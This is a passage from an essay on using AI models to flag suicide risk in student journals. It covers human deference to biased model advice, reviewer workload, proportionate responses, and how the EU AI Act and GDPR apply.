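| Participants and form of advice | Unbiased model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, recommendation | 2.74 | 2.82 |
| Clinicians, flag | 1.57 | 0.87 |
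| Others, recommendation | 2.87 | 3.82 |
| Others, flag | 1.18 | 0.99 |

If 30% of clinicians would send the police to a call without such a recommendation, an odds ratio of 2.74 means that about 54% would do so with it. With a flag from the unbiased model, about 40% would send them.

Adam and colleagues conclude that flags leave people enough room to correct the model's mistakes. That may be true of the clinicians, who followed the unbiased model's flags and ignored the biased model's, though the researchers can't say for certain why. But the people without clinical training seem to have largely ignored the flags from both models. Flags may therefore protect against bad advice mostly because they have less influence overall, in which case they also help less when the model is right. The participants were also responding to invented callers in an online survey and were not accountable to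 anyone for their decisions.

Still, this is a reason to prefer "this entry mentions no contact with friends since Sunday" to "refer to Psychological Services". CS-Guide's output is a list of interventions, which is the form that people followed most. *Owning Decisions* makes the related philosophical argument that a system that only describes leaves the value judgement to a person. But its descriptions aren't neutral. "Possible suicide risk" and "tired and isolated" could both describe the student with the statistics exam, and an official would react very differently to them.

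Quoted evidence may not stop reviewers from deferring to the model's label. Adam and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations failed to solve this problem and sometimes made people worse at noticing a model's mistakes. As a simple precaution, the reviewer can read the entry and write down an opinion before seeing the label. The precaution may matter beyond the single case, because *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* raises the possibility that people who have worked with a biased system later repeat its errors without it. A university can check its own reviewers by occasionally slipping in an entry with a label known to be wrong.

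Review also fails if there are too many flags. In the earlier example of 10,000 students, one round of screening produced 670 flags. Spending half an hour on each would take 335 hours, which would require about nine full-time staff if the students write weekly. With two staff, the review would be mostly nominal, with only a few minutes for each flag and no conversation.

### Matching the response to the evidence

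Even a careful reviewer will sometimes be wrong, so what happens next should depend on how much staff know. The expected-cost threshold gives the reason, and in practice it could lead to rules like these:

| What staff know | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| The program flagged an entry | A trained person reads it |
| The reader is worried too, or can't tell | A private conversation |
| The student says they are struggling | Help that the student agrees to, such as counselling or more time for an assignment |
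| The student has stated an intention to end their life | An emergency response at once |
| A clinician has assessed the student and found a serious risk that help on campus can't reduce | A discussion of leave, with the student's own evidence |

The program's label belongs only in the first row. If someone cites it again in a meeting about leave, alongside the opinion of a reader who had seen the label, one guess by a model starts to look like two independent pieces of evidence.

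Support should also stay separate from discipline. The people who read journals to help students shouldn't punish them or decide on their funding, and the people who do shouldn't see those journals. A student who has heard about the 13-year-old arrested in Tennessee over a joke has a good reason not to write anything in a journal.

The evidence for this separation consists of cases like hers, since nobody seems to have compared institutions that keep the two apart with institutions that don't. Schools also can't always keep them apart. A credible threat against other people has to reach whoever can protect them, and a law like Tennessee's can take the choice away from the school. In a small college, the dean who offers help may also run the disciplinary hearings, in which case the notice to students should say so.

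### What European law requires

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the use of AI "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban appears to cover a model that reads a student's journal for signs of distress, because the article doesn't specify a type of data.

The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* take a narrower view. The Act defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that works from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour such as their face, voice or way of typing. For consistency, the guidelines apply the same limit to the ban. They state that inferring emotions from written text isn't based on biometric data and so falls outside it. The results are rather strange:

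| System at a university | Under the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Infers distress from the words of a journal | Not banned |
| Infers distress from how the student types the journal | Banned |
| Infers distress from the voice in a spoken diary | Banned |
| Looks for depression in students' faces | Banned, with no medical exception |

The guidelines' example of text analysis is a program that identifies the tone of an article, which is very different from one that looks for depression in a student's diary. The guidelines aren't binding, so a court could read the ban more broadly. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* and Kupiec's *Teaching without emotions* also treat text as outside the ban.

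Kupiec argues that the main reason for the ban is the power institutions have over students, and that even a perfectly accurate system would be objectionable. If that is right, it's hard to see why it should matter whether the university learns of a student's despair from their face or their journal. One possible answer is that students choose what to write but have less control over their expressions, though this answer is weaker when the journal is compulsory.

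Under the guidelines, an institution that relies on the medical and safety exception must ask whether a less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose, and it can't use the data for anything else. These conditions don't apply to journals, but they would suit them well.

The Act also has a category of "high-risk" systems, which are legal but must meet requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. Not every system in education belongs to it, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the four uses that do:

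- deciding on admission or access to an institution, programme or course
- evaluating learning outcomes, such as grading that counts towards a final result
- assessing what level of education a person should receive
- detecting cheating and other prohibited behaviour during tests

A system that reads journals and suggests a conversation with a counsellor doesn't fit any of these uses. The closest example in the draft is a system that monitors hallways and cafeterias and alerts staff to bullying. The European Commission places that system outside the fourth use because it has nothing to do with tests.

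The answer could change if the output affected a student's place. The draft describes access as whether a person may enrol or enter a course, and it counts a program that determines eligibility for a scholarship as high-risk. A journal system intended to help decide whether a student may return from leave could plausibly count as determining access, though the draft doesn't discuss leave. Adding a human reviewer or splitting the system into smaller programs that work together wouldn't take it out of the high-risk category. Systems that only do minor tasks, such as sorting files, are exempt unless they profile people.

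These duties don't apply until 2 December 2027. An amendment postponed them from August 2026, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to text. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that a system outside the AI Act's bans can still be unlawful under other laws such as the GDPR. Before the AI Act existed, Hungary's data protection authority ordered a bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded calls, treating the recordings as ordinary personal data.

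Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An automatic suspension would clearly count, while an automatic email with the counselling service's opening hours probably wouldn't. One exception is when the person explicitly consents, but they can still contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

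A dean who approves every flag without reading the journal might not satisfy this rule. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a label such as "high risk" if staff nearly always follow it.

A label about a student's mental health would probably also count as health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly. The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate enough for its purpose. Kupiec thinks that inferred emotions can hardly meet this standard, because nobody can verify what a person feels. Kupiec is discussing faces and voices, and the argument may go too far for writing, since staff can ask the student. But by the same reasoning, a university that stores the label without asking seems to be in a weak position.

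### The objection about delay

These safeguards take time, which a student in danger may not have. Suppose a student writes on Sunday night that they can't go on, a reviewer opens the entry on Monday afternoon, and someone talks with the student on Wednesday. If the student dies before then, it won't comfort the family that the procedure was fair to everyone else. A system without human review could have alerted someone within minutes, and supporters of school monitoring can point to students whom a fast alert may have saved.

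Most of the safeguards don't cause any delay at that moment, however. The university tests the system and informs students before anyone writes an entry, and a model produces a graded label about as quickly as "true" or "false". The review does cause delay, but it can be fast when necessary. If an entry contains an explicit statement about suicide, the system can alert a person on call, who reads it in a minute and phones the student as the first part of the emergency response. The program could also show every student, flagged or not, the number of a crisis service without waiting for the review.

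False flags also delay help for students in danger. If one counsellor saw 15 students a day in random order, the 670 flags from the earlier example would take 45 working days to clear, and a student in danger would wait about 22 on average. Raising the specificity from 95% to 98.2% would cut the flags to about 356 and the average wait to about 12 working days.

The objection is still reasonable where a university has no one on call. Eventually a student in danger will write something on a Friday night that nobody reads until Monday, and a program allowed to call the police might have helped. It would also send the police to students who were joking, and there are no figures to show how many such visits there would be for each real emergency. Until it can pay for someone to be on call, the university should say on the page where students write that nobody will read the entry before Monday,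 and give the number of a service that answers at night.
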